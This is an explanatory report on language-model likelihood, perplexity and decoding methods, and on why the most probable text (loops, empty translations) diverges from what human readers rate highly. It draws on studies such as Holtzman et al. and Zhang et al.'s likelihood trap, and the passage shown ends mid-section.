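# Why next-token likelihood and human judgments of text quality come apart

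## What do prediction loss, likelihood and perplexity measure?

A language model is a computer program that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers first train large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, to predict each next piece as accurately as possible in an enormous body of human writing, much of it from the web. To produce text, the model picks a continuation based on its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

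The text that a language model rates most probable is often repetitive or empty, even when the model can produce better text. A model that predicts human writing better also does not always write better. To see how this can happen, we need a few quantities from information theory (the mathematics of communication), and we need to keep track of which text each quantity describes.

### From next tokens to whole texts

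Models read and predict text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A vocabulary can be large: the open model OLMo 2 1B has 100,278 distinct tokens, as Scheibner, Smith and Bialek note in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025). The chain rule of probability turns next-token predictions into a probability for a whole text. Write q for the model and x₁ … xₙ for the tokens, and read the upright bar as "given":

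q(x₁ … xₙ) = q(x₁) × q(x₂ | x₁) × … × q(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

This product is the text's likelihood. It shrinks as a text grows, because each new token multiplies it by a number no greater than one, so likelihoods of texts of different lengths are hard to compare. Prediction loss gets round this by taking logarithms and averaging over the tokens:

loss = −(1/n) × [ln q(x₁) + ln q(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln q(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

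With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; with base-2 logarithms it is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = e^loss = q(x₁ … xₙ)^(−1/n)

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, supply the numbers for an example. Their model comes from 9,332 queries to an old dialogue system about restaurants in Berkeley, California. It looks only one word back, which makes it tiny by current standards, but the arithmetic is the same for any size of model. For the sentence "i want english food" it gives:

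| Token | Probability, given the token before | Negative logarithm (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| i | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| want | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| english | 0.0011 | 6.81 |
| food | 0.5 | 0.69 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives a likelihood of about 0.000045. The negative logarithms add up to 10.0, so the loss is 2.5 nats per token and the perplexity is e^2.5, or about 12.2. One unexpected word, "english", accounts for more than two thirds of the 10.0.

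The textbook's calculation also includes a marker for the end of the sentence, with probability 0.68, which lowers the likelihood to 0.000031. But if the marker counts as a fifth token, the average loss drops to about 2.08 nats and the perplexity to 8.0. Adding an easily predicted token can therefore make a sentence less probable as a whole but more predictable per token on average.

Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely options that would leave a predictor just as uncertain. It is 1 for a model that gives every actual token a probability of 1, and equals the vocabulary size for a model that spreads its probability evenly. It becomes infinite if the model gives an actual token a probability of zero (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). Jurafsky and Martin illustrate perplexity with a language of three colour words. On the string "red red red red blue", a model that gives each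 colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3, while one that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89. On *Wall Street Journal* text, they report a perplexity of 962 for a model that ignores context, 170 for one that looks back one word and 109 for one that looks back two.

Perplexities are comparable only between models that divide text into the same tokens. To compare models that divide text differently, researchers often divide the total loss by the number of characters or bytes in the text, which does not depend on the tokenizer.

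### The floor under the loss

How low can the loss go? Treat the people who wrote the training text as a source that emits texts with certain probabilities, and call that distribution p. This is an idealisation, since nobody can write p down, but it makes the target of training precise. The expected loss of model q on human text is the average of −ln q(x) over texts x from p. Adding and subtracting ln p(x) splits it in two:

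E_p[−ln q(x)] = E_p[−ln p(x)] + E_p[ln p(x) − ln q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

Here E_p means the average over human text. H(p) is the entropy, the average negative log-probability of human texts under the human distribution itself. KL(p ‖ q) is the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model, which is the extra loss caused by the difference between them. These are totals for whole texts; dividing by the length gives the loss per token. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the expected loss cannot fall below the entropy and reaches it only when the model equals the human distribution. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, call the entropy term the irreducible loss and the KL term the reducible one.

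A model's expected loss is lowest when its probabilities match the proportions in which human writers choose each word, including the rare ones. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a model with a four-word vocabulary that continues the phrase "So long and thanks for" with "all" (probability 0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) or "that" (0.08). If human writers continued the phrase in these proportions, the entropy would be 1.21 nats, and the model's loss would equal it. A model that gave every word a probability of 0.25 would have a higher loss, 1.39. Favouring the most common word would also raise the loss. A model that gave "all" 0.59 and the other words 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02 would have a loss of 1.32, and one that gave "all" a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss, because it would give no probability to words that writers sometimes use.

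For real text, the value of the floor, which is the text's entropy, is unknown. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next character of a text. Language models assign probabilities instead of guessing, and since no predictor's expected loss can be lower than the entropy, each model's average loss gives an upper bound on it. Scheibner and colleagues ran four models on web text and found their loss per character still falling after about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the lowest loss among its models as a rough estimate, about 0.71 bits (0.49 nats) per byte. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, working with web text from August 2026, use a floor of about 0.32 nats per byte and test values from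 0.26 to 0.33. The two figures come from different texts and methods, so the gap between them is not surprising, but with the floor this uncertain, a model's loss alone does not show how far the model is from the human distribution.

This difficulty doesn't arise when comparing two models on the same text. The entropy is the same for both and cancels out, so the difference between their expected losses is exactly the difference between their KL divergences.

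### Turning probabilities into a text

At each step, a model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a decoding procedure uses these probabilities to choose one. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token, so in the example it continues with "all".

However, the most probable first token doesn't always lead to the most probable text. Suppose the first token is "all" with probability 0.44 or "the" with probability 0.33. The most likely next token has probability 0.30 after "all" and 0.60 after "the". Greedy decoding picks "all" and produces a two-token continuation with probability 0.44 × 0.30 = 0.13, missing one with probability 0.33 × 0.60 = 0.20. Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step, so with a beam of two it would keep both "all" and "the" and find the better pair. But it can still miss the mode, which is the single most probable text. A vocabulary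 of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^100 texts of twenty tokens, too many to check one by one.

Pure sampling involves no search. It draws each token at random with exactly the probability the model gives it, so that over many draws "all" comes up 44% of the time and "that" 8%. Between greedy decoding and pure sampling lie several methods that draw at random from an altered list:

| Next token | Pure sampling | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
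|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| the | 0.33 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| your | 0.15 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.16 |
| that | 0.08 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature sampling raises every probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

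Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. In the example, k = 2 keeps only "all" and "the". *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The probabilities of "all" and "the" add up to only 0.77, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps "your" as well.

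Holtzman and colleagues designed nucleus sampling because a fixed k suits some contexts and fails in others. A small k excludes most of the reasonable tokens when dozens or hundreds could come next. When one token has nearly all the probability, a large k includes unsuitable tokens, and rescaling raises their probabilities above those the model assigned. The number of tokens in a nucleus varies with the context. This report uses "truncated sampling" to refer to both top-k and nucleus sampling.

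Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues observe in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) that each of these methods becomes greedy decoding at one end of its range and pure sampling at the other.

Lowering the temperature token by token differs from sharpening the distribution over whole texts. Suppose a model starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5. Starting with A leads to two possible texts with overall probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and starting with B leads to two texts with 0.25 each. Because A and B are equally likely as first tokens, changing the temperature at that step leaves them equally likely. But squaring the probabilities of the four whole texts (a temperature of 0.5) and rescaling gives the texts that start with A a combined probability of 58%, because the most probable text is one of them.

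### Three uses of the same probabilities

Developers train a language model, or compare two models by their loss, on a fixed set of human-written text. The better model by this measure is the one that assigns the text a higher probability. The model predicts each token from the human-written tokens before it, not from its own output. Prediction loss therefore measures how well a model predicts human writing and doesn't directly measure the quality of the text the model generates.

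Greedy decoding and beam search keep the model fixed and search for text that it assigns high probability. The expected loss is an average over human writing, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the text these searches find, which may not resemble typical human writing.

In scoring, someone computes the likelihood or perplexity of a finished text under a fixed model and uses the result to judge the text. This works well for catching errors. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a speech recogniser choosing between "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish". Scoring works less well when the alternatives differ in meaning. Their restaurant model gives "i want chinese food" a likelihood of about 0.00028, six times that of "i want english food". That ratio reflects what people in Berkeley asked for, and neither sentence is better written. Likelihood can also be a poor measure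 of quality, since readers' ratings rise with it only up to a point and then fall, a pattern known as the likelihood trap.

### How people judge quality

Human judgment enters through ratings or through choices between texts. Zhang and colleagues define the quality of a text generator as the average human judgment of the texts it produces:

Q(g) = E_g[HJ(x)]

Here g is the distribution of texts that the model and its decoder produce together, and HJ(x) is a person's judgment of text x. The prediction loss averages over texts from p, the distribution of human text, rather than from g. Changing only the decoder can therefore greatly change the quality of the output without changing the model's loss on human text.

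Zhang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate responses on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality" to see how quality varied with likelihood. Such ratings are noisy because people disagree about what deserves a four. To compare decoders, the team showed each worker five continuations of the same prompt and compared that worker's ratings in pairs. The higher-rated text in each pair scored +1 and the lower −1, and ties scored 0. These pairwise scores varied much less than the raw ratings. The team also fixed every continuation at 30 tokens because very short samples are hard to judge.

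People's choices between two texts can be used for training as well as measurement. After a base model has learned to predict text, it can go through preference training, in which people typically mark one of two continuations as accepted and the other as rejected, and developers train the model to produce the accepted kind. These judgments are expensive to collect. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe imitating human text as a proxy that developers optimise in place of the quality they want, and the choice of decoder as a later correction.

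## What does a model write when it is made to produce its most probable text?

In 2019, Holtzman and colleagues compared human writing with the output of greedy decoding, beam search and several kinds of sampling. They used OpenAI's GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. The prompts were opening paragraphs, at most 40 tokens long, from web documents outside the training set. They generated 5,000 passages with each decoder, ending each passage at an end-of-document token or after 200 tokens.

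### Loops and gibberish from GPT-2

The team calculated each passage's perplexity under GPT-2, the model that produced it, so a low figure means the text is highly probable under that model. They counted a passage as repetitive if a phrase occurred at least three times at the end.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
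| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The perplexity of 12.38 for human text corresponds to a geometric average probability of about 8% per token. Greedy decoding raises the average to 67%, and nearly three quarters of its passages end in a loop.

Beam search finds slightly more probable text than greedy decoding and loops less often, but this doesn't mean it writes better. Holtzman and colleagues found that repetition fell with wider beams largely because the passages got shorter. In one of their examples, beams of 64 or more made both GPT-2 Large and the larger GPT-2 XL end the text immediately after the prompt.

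Text produced by pure sampling almost never loops, but its perplexity is nearly twice that of human text, and its passages were the hardest to understand. One included an invented species of bird called "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues attribute these problems to the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens whose individual probabilities are very low but whose total probability is too high. Even if unsuitable tokens had a combined probability of only 1% at each step, 87% of 200-token passages would contain at least one, and the model would then have to continue from it.

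Nucleus sampling comes close to the human figures in both columns, though the threshold p can be tuned to match human perplexity, so that match is less impressive than it looks. Top-k sampling also comes close with k = 640 (perplexity 13.82, repetition 0.28%). Loops become more common at settings that favour probable tokens more strongly. Repetition was 0.66% at a temperature of 0.9 and 0.78% for top-k with k = 40. Combining k = 40 with a temperature of 0.7, a common choice at the time, lowered perplexity to 3.48 and raised repetition to 8.86%.

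The team also asked people to judge how typical the passages were, with 20 annotators for each of 200 passages per decoder. They then trained a classifier to tell human from machine text using only these judgments and the model's probabilities. The score, HUSE, is high when the classifier makes many errors. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, top-k with k = 640 scored 0.94, pure sampling scored 0.67, and top-k with k = 40 scored 0.19. To get usable scores for the truncated methods, the team had to mix some of the model's original distribution back in, because a method that gives most tokens zero probability is easy to detect. HUSE measures how closely text resembles human writing, including its variety, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that readers disliked the text.

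### Would a better search find better text?

Holtzman and colleagues argue that a better search would not lead GPT-2 to text like the human passages, because those passages are much less probable than what beam search already finds. A 200-token passage with the perplexity of the beam search text is about 10^184 times more probable than one with the perplexity of the human text. Beam search examines only a tiny fraction of possible texts and may miss more probable ones, but finding them would mean moving even further from the probability of the human passages. People rarely write several highly predictable words in a row before choosing a less probable and more informative one.

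This is strong evidence about typical human writing, but a good passage unlike anything in the sample of human text could still be more probable than the loops. Ruling that out would require finding the mode.

Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human writing is much less probable than the text a search finds because people avoid stating the obvious. They draw on Paul Grice, a philosopher of language who described the maxims that people follow in conversation. One maxim is to be as informative as the situation requires, and speakers who follow it avoid text in which every word is as predictable as possible. The team concluded that larger models or better architectures were unlikely to solve the problem as long as developers trained them to predict one word at a time.

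The paper does not test the conjecture, for example by comparing writers who have more or less reason to be informative. The conjecture also explains bland text better than loops. The team observed that GPT-2 gives a phrase a higher probability each time it is repeated, and writers' wish to avoid the obvious doesn't explain this.

### Wider beams and worse translations

Choosing the most probable text is more likely to work in translation, because the source sentence fixes the meaning and so good outputs resemble each other far more than good continuations of a story do. Beam search has long been the standard decoder for translation. Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which measures the overlap of words and phrases with a human reference on a scale from 0 to 100.

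In older translation systems, which relied on counts of words and phrases, wider beams generally improved the output, with diminishing returns. But in neural systems, Koehn and Knowles (2017) found in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, quality peaked at a width between 30 and 50 in almost all cases and then fell, mainly because the translations became shorter. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018), which gave the problem its name, reports that quality starts to fall at a width of only 5 or 10.

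Besides shortening output, searching for more probable translations can produce more copies of the source sentence, an error that also occurs in training data. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) studied these copies in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*. Wider beams found more probable outputs, but from English to French the share of copies rose from 2.6% with greedy decoding to 3.5% with a beam of 20. When the team replaced 10% of an English–German training set with copies, accuracy more than halved for every beam width they tested except greedy decoding.

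### Exact search and the empty translation

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found an English–German model's most probable translation of each of 2,169 English news sentences. The model was a Transformer, the same type of neural network as GPT-2 and most current language models. Stahlberg and Byrne could not check every possible translation, so they needed a way to rule out nearly all of them in bulk.

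Their method relies on the fact that adding a token to a text always lowers its probability. Once the beginning of a translation is less probable than a complete translation the search has already found, every continuation of it will be less probable too, so the search can skip them all.

Suppose beam search has found a good 20-token translation and the model gives each token a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.7^20, or about 0.0008. Exact search starts with this as the probability to beat and goes through the possible outputs branch by branch, always trying the end-of-sentence marker before any word. If the model gives a probability of 0.002 to ending the sentence before the first word, the empty translation becomes the best so far, and the probability to beat rises to 0.002. The search then discards any first word with a probability below 0.002, along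 with every translation that begins with it. It discards the good translation after 18 tokens, when its probability has fallen to about 0.0016. When no branches remain, the best translation found is certain to be the mode.

In this example the mode is an empty string, and for the real model the same was true of 51.8% of the sentences:

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to the reference | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
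|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 beams | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search's mistakes had hidden the problem. At the first step, the search compares the empty translation with single words, whose probabilities don't yet account for the rest of the sentence. If ten words each have a first-step probability above 0.002, a beam of 10 drops the empty translation and can't return to it. A wider beam is more likely to keep it. As the other candidates get longer, their probabilities fall until the empty translation is the most probable candidate. This helps explain why translations got shorter and worse as researchers widened the beam. Even with a beam of 100, though, the search missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences.

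The same kind of model can therefore be useful with one decoder and useless with another. By 2019, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies already had neural translation in their products (Stahlberg, 2019, *Neural Machine Translation*).

The problem was worst for long sentences. The most probable translation was empty for almost all source sentences of more than 40 tokens. Across the test set, it was empty for 47.7% of sentences in a recurrent network (an older design that reads text one token at a time) and 41.2% in a convolutional one. The rate was still 25.8% in a larger and more accurate Transformer, though the drop suggests that better models have this problem less often.

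When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty output by requiring translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the most probable translations were still less than half the source's length. But when they fixed the length at that of the beam search translation, exact search matched beam search at 37.0 BLEU. With the length of the human reference, it reached 37.9. (These scores are higher than those in the table because they cover only the 48.3% of sentences for which the slower constrained searches finished in time.) So in translation, the most probable text of a suitable length was good, and the main fault was in how the model ranked texts of different lengths. Dividing the log-probability by the length, a common remedy, corrected most of the problem, but exact search still scored 36.4, slightly below ordinary beam search.

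GPT-2's loops are a different failure. Greedy decoding produced them in long passages, without any search that favoured short ones.

### Newer models on open-ended text

GPT-2 and the translation systems of the late 2010s are small and old by today's standards. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, repeated the comparison with Llama 2 7B, a model that Meta released in 2023. They tested both the base model and a chat version with further training on instructions and preferences. For open-ended text they used MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human texts, with 100 as the best score. Higher is better in every row:

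| Task | Base: greedy | Base: beam | Base: nucleus | Chat: greedy | Chat: beam | Chat: nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing news (MAUVE) | 40.1 | 41.3 | 95.2 | 58.3 | 71.0 | 76.8 |
| Continuing Wikipedia (MAUVE) | 23.5 | 27.4 | 96.6 | 77.7 | 87.2 | 80.5 |
| Continuing books (MAUVE) | 13.1 | 17.5 | 96.0 | 80.7 | 94.9 | 91.5 |
| School mathematics (% correct) | 13.9 | 17.2 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 28.8 | 24.3 |
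| Programming, HumanEval (% correct) | 12.8 | 15.2 | 9.2 | 12.8 | 14.0 | 13.4 |
| German to English (BLEU) | 28.8 | 30.1 | 22.7 | – | – | – |

As with GPT-2, greedy decoding and beam search do very badly when the base model writes open-ended text, and Shi and colleagues found considerable repetition in the output. On mathematics, programming and translation, beam search beats nucleus sampling. Summarisation was an exception among the more constrained tasks. On one set of news articles, beam search scored 21.9 for overlap with the reference summaries, while greedy decoding scored 27.2.

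The chat version is much less sensitive to the decoder. Beam search even scores higher on MAUVE than nucleus sampling does on Wikipedia and books. Shi and colleagues point out that the chat model repeats itself far less and concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. When it continued news articles, its average entropy per token was 0.52, compared with 2.37 for the base model, so different decoders often choose the same token. However, MAUVE measures resemblance to human text, not which continuations readers would prefer.

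More recent work on open-ended text is consistent with the base-model results, although much of it is less direct. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) generated passages on genetics with Pythia 6.9B, a base model, and counted six-token stretches in which every token had a probability of at least 0.9. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.2 raised the count from 1,337 to 8,787 and made the output more repetitive. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still describes beam search as prone to repetition and poorly suited to dialogue and stories.

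Loops also occur in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports them under greedy and low-temperature decoding, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 to avoid loops.

### Newer models on translation and code

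Narrow beam search still works well in translation. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) compared a beam of 5 with truncated sampling at a temperature of 0.7 in translation systems built on large language models. Beam search was slower but gave consistently better translations.

Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, translated from English into 124 languages with NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model from 2022, using beams of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Roughly half of the languages benefited from the widest beam. The researchers stopped at 7 because earlier research had found very wide beams ineffective, so their results don't show whether the old decline with wider beams has disappeared. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) still found that decline in a multilingual system, where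 wider beams more often produced text in the wrong language and BLEU fell significantly as a result.

For code, the choice between greedy decoding and temperature sampling may matter little. *EVALOOOP* (2025) had 13 language models alternate between writing code and summarising it, and counted how many rounds they could sustain. The average was 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling.

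### When more probable answers are more often correct

Some recent work deliberately favours high likelihood. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sharpen the distribution over whole answers by raising each answer's probability to a power α greater than 1. They can't calculate this distribution directly, so they approximate it with a program that picks a random position in a draft and rewrites everything after it. The program is more likely to keep the new version if it is more probable relative to the old one, with a correction for how likely the rewriting step is to produce each version.

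This greatly improved the performance of base models such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, programming and science questions. The results nearly matched, and sometimes exceeded, those of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. The method still samples, so it favours probable answers without necessarily producing the most probable one.

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result. They ran beam search over reasoning steps, each about a paragraph long, on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. With a beam of k, the program generated k continuations for each of k partial solutions and kept the k best. When it chose the solutions with the lowest perplexity, widening the beam from 1 to 4 raised the success rate by only 0.1 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and lowered it by 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and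 3.9 for Mistral 7B. The two declines are uncertain, since the standard errors at a width of 4 were 3.4 and 2.7 points. When a separate model trained to judge whether each step was correct chose the solutions instead, the best widths raised the success rate by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

Dalal and colleagues explain the difference by treating each score as true quality plus random noise. Choosing the highest score then favours candidates whose noise happens to raise their scores, and this effect grows with the number of wrong candidates. If one of 16 candidates is correct, its true quality must exceed that of the others by about 1.7 standard deviations of the noise for its expected score to match that of the best of the 15 wrong ones. Perplexity is too noisy a measure of correctness to provide that gap. In 25 cases where a single sample was right and the beam of 4 was wrong, the wrong solution consistently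 had the lower perplexity.

Whether sharpening helps depends on how likelihood relates to correctness on the question at hand. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derive the exact relationship. Let P be the probability that an answer drawn from the sharpened distribution is correct, and let δ be the average log-probability of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones. Then

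dP/dα = P(1 − P)δ

If half of the answers are correct and δ is 2 nats, P initially rises at a rate of 0.5 per unit of α. If δ is negative, sharpening makes correct answers rarer. The sign of δ can change as α increases, because sharpening gives more and more weight to the most probable answers in each group. As α grows without limit, the model ends up giving only its single most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

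On 20 mathematics questions, Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy on one was highest at α = 16, while accuracy on another was already perfect at α = 2. Using α = 4 for all of them, as Karan and Du had done, gave accuracy 17 percentage points lower than using the best α for each question.

The derivation also works if a reader's rating replaces the verdict of correct or incorrect. Sharpening then raises the average rating as long as ratings and log-likelihood are positively correlated among the texts the sharpened distribution produces.

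## How do readers' ratings change as text becomes more probable?

Zhang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations by the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The continuations ranged in likelihood from near-impossible strings to text in which most tokens were easy to predict.

Average ratings rose with likelihood over most of the range, peaked at a log-likelihood of −58.09, and then fell. Zhang and colleagues called this pattern the likelihood trap, and believed they were the first to measure the whole curve rather than just its two ends.

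### Where the ratings turn

Every continuation had exactly 30 tokens, which makes it easy to convert log-likelihoods into perplexities. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual in this field, the turning point corresponds to a perplexity of e^(58.09/30), or about 6.9. The same calculation works for the examples the team published, which continue a prompt about an American football team and another about a company's telephone menu:

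| Prompt | Continuation | Log-likelihood | Perplexity | Average probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | Copies the prompt | −14 | 1.6 | 63% |
| Telephone | Copies the prompt | −23 | 2.2 | 46% |
| – | *Turning point* | −58.09 | 6.9 | 14% |
| Football | Plausible news text | −74 | 11.8 | 8.5% |
| Telephone | Plausible complaint | −86 | 17.6 | 5.7% |
| Telephone | Gibberish | −229 | about 2,070 | 0.05% |

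The football continuation at −14 starts with a sensible phrase about the team's position in its division, then repeats the prompt word for word.

The plausible examples have a perplexity close to that of Holtzman and colleagues' human-written passages (12.4), and the repetitive ones are close to their greedily decoded passages (1.5). The turning point lies in between. The comparison is rough because Holtzman and colleagues' passages were longer and continued different prompts.

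The bias toward short outputs seen in translation can't explain the fall in ratings, because no continuation could become more probable by ending early.

Zhang and colleagues also report that less than 0.5% of GPT-2's samples were more probable than the turning point. Among texts drawn at random from the model, the more probable ones will therefore tend to be better. The trap matters mainly for methods that favor high-likelihood text, such as greedy decoding and beam search.

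### How reliable are the ratings?

The curve has only about 20 points, each the average rating of five sentences with similar likelihoods. Those points are enough to show that ratings rise and then fall, but reporting the peak's position to two decimals makes it look much more certain than it is.

Individual ratings were also noisy. Of 550 crowdworkers who took a qualification test, 136 passed by rating five sample continuations correctly or nearly so. (The paper's main text gives the pool size as 146.) When five of these workers rated each of 150 sets of continuations, their agreement on which of two texts was better had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.1964. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If they would agree 40% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.1964 means they agreed about 52% of the time.

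The team calculated this kappa from its comparison of decoders, not from the ratings behind the curve, but the curve depends on the same kind of judgment. Averages over many ratings were more stable. When the team sent the same 150 sets to workers at midnight and again at noon, both groups preferred nucleus sampling to top-k and temperature sampling and strongly disliked pure sampling.

### Selective sampling

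If ratings peak at a known likelihood, a decoder could favour more probable texts up to just below that likelihood. Zhang and colleagues built such a decoder, which they called selective sampling. It sharpens the distribution over whole texts, which differs from lowering the temperature token by token, as the first section showed.

Sharpening whole texts seems to require adding up the probabilities of every possible text, so that the new probabilities sum to one. Selective sampling avoids this by drawing texts from the model and throwing most of them away:

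1. Draw a complete text x by pure sampling.
2. Discard it if its log-likelihood is above the cutoff α, which the team set at the turning point, −58.09.
3. Otherwise keep it with probability e^((ln q(x) − α)(1/τ − 1)), where τ is the temperature.

The model produces each text x with probability q(x), and the third step multiplies this probability by a number proportional to q(x)^(1/τ − 1). The remaining texts therefore follow a distribution proportional to q(x)^(1/τ), which is exactly the sharpened distribution below the cutoff.

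At a temperature of 0.9, for example, the program keeps about 81% of texts with a log-likelihood of −60, 17% of those at −74 and 4.5% of those at −86. The cutoff also makes the method much faster, because without it the program would have to allow for texts with probabilities close to 1 and would keep only about 0.03% of texts at −74.

Zhang and colleagues compared selective sampling with temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling, using 48 prompts and five settings for each method. Workers rated nearly 10,000 samples, which gave over 38,000 pairwise scores. Settings that reduce variety generally get higher ratings, so a simple ranking would favour whichever method happened to have the most restrictive settings. The team therefore estimated the entropy of each decoder's output as a measure of diversity and compared ratings at similar levels of entropy. Their overall objective for a decoder g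 was

G(g) = Q(g) + λH(g)

Here Q is average rated quality, H is entropy, and λ is how much variety matters for the task. A chatbot that always answers "I don't know" gives a reasonable reply each time but is a poor conversation partner, so dialogue needs a large λ. For translation, λ can be close to zero.

Pure sampling had the most variety and the lowest ratings. Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling performed similarly over much of the range of variety, but when variety was low, nucleus sampling performed best of the three and temperature sampling worst. Selective sampling did consistently worse than all three, even though it was designed to use the part of the curve where ratings rise with likelihood.

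### Why selective sampling lost

Zhang and colleagues suggest that token-by-token decoders do more than raise the likelihood of the whole text. For example, a 30-token text in which every token has a probability of 8.5% has a log-likelihood of about −74. Another 30-token text has the same log-likelihood if 29 tokens have a probability of 12% and the last has a probability of about 1 in 270,000. The second text probably contains a word that makes no sense in context. Top-k and nucleus sampling would almost always exclude that word, and a low temperature would make it much rarer. Selective sampling depends only on the total likelihood, so it does not distinguish between the two texts.

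The team tested this explanation by pairing samples from other decoders with pure samples of the same total likelihood. Workers clearly preferred the text from temperature sampling at 0.7, but the difference was less clear for the other two decoder settings. The temperature result shows that likelihood alone does not determine quality, and that the rating curve could look different if another decoder had produced the texts.

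The other explanation is that the turning point depends on the prompt. Some prompts have many natural continuations and others only a few, so a log-likelihood of −58 can be exceptional for one prompt and ordinary for another. With a single cutoff for all prompts, selective sampling discarded almost no samples on some prompts and nearly half on others, and on those it kept the worse samples. The team suggested that adapting the cutoff to each prompt might work better but did not test this.

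This variation also qualifies the claim that less than 0.5% of samples lie beyond the turning point. If half the samples from just one of 48 equally weighted prompts lay beyond it, they would make up about 1% of all samples. The histogram with the 0.5% figure shows samples from a single prompt, so the figure probably does not hold for all prompts.

### Does good text contain a particular amount of information?

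Zhang and colleagues did not investigate what causes the trap. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) proposes an explanation based on communication. In information theory, a text's information is its negative log-probability, so predictable text contains little information and surprising text contains a lot. If people try to communicate efficiently without being misunderstood, they should avoid both extremes. Text with too little information may bore readers, and text with too much is hard to process.

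Their expected information hypothesis states that text which people perceive as human-like usually contains an amount of information close to the entropy of human language:

H(p) − ε ≤ −ln p(x) ≤ H(p) + ε

The hypothesis does not specify the size of ε. The team used a model q in place of p and estimated its entropy for each prompt by averaging the information in 100 pure samples. They treat being human-like as necessary but not sufficient for high quality. The idea resembles the typical set in information theory, which contains sequences whose information is close to the average, but the formal theory does not apply directly to most language models.

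The team tested the hypothesis on stories from a medium-sized GPT-2 and news summaries from BART, a Meta model designed for tasks such as summarisation. They generated the texts with greedy decoding, several forms of beam search, pure sampling, top-k, nucleus sampling and a method that draws 32 samples and picks the one most similar to the rest. Five people rated each story for fluency and naturalness, and each summary for quality and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 7. This produced over 3,000 annotated examples.

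The information content of human-written texts and of the model's best-rated texts clustered around the model's entropy. The worst-rated texts tended to contain much less information, even after the team adjusted for length. Readers ranked the human text first in 47% of cases and tied for first in another 16%.

The team then ran two statistical tests, taking one standard deviation of the information in the model's samples as ε:

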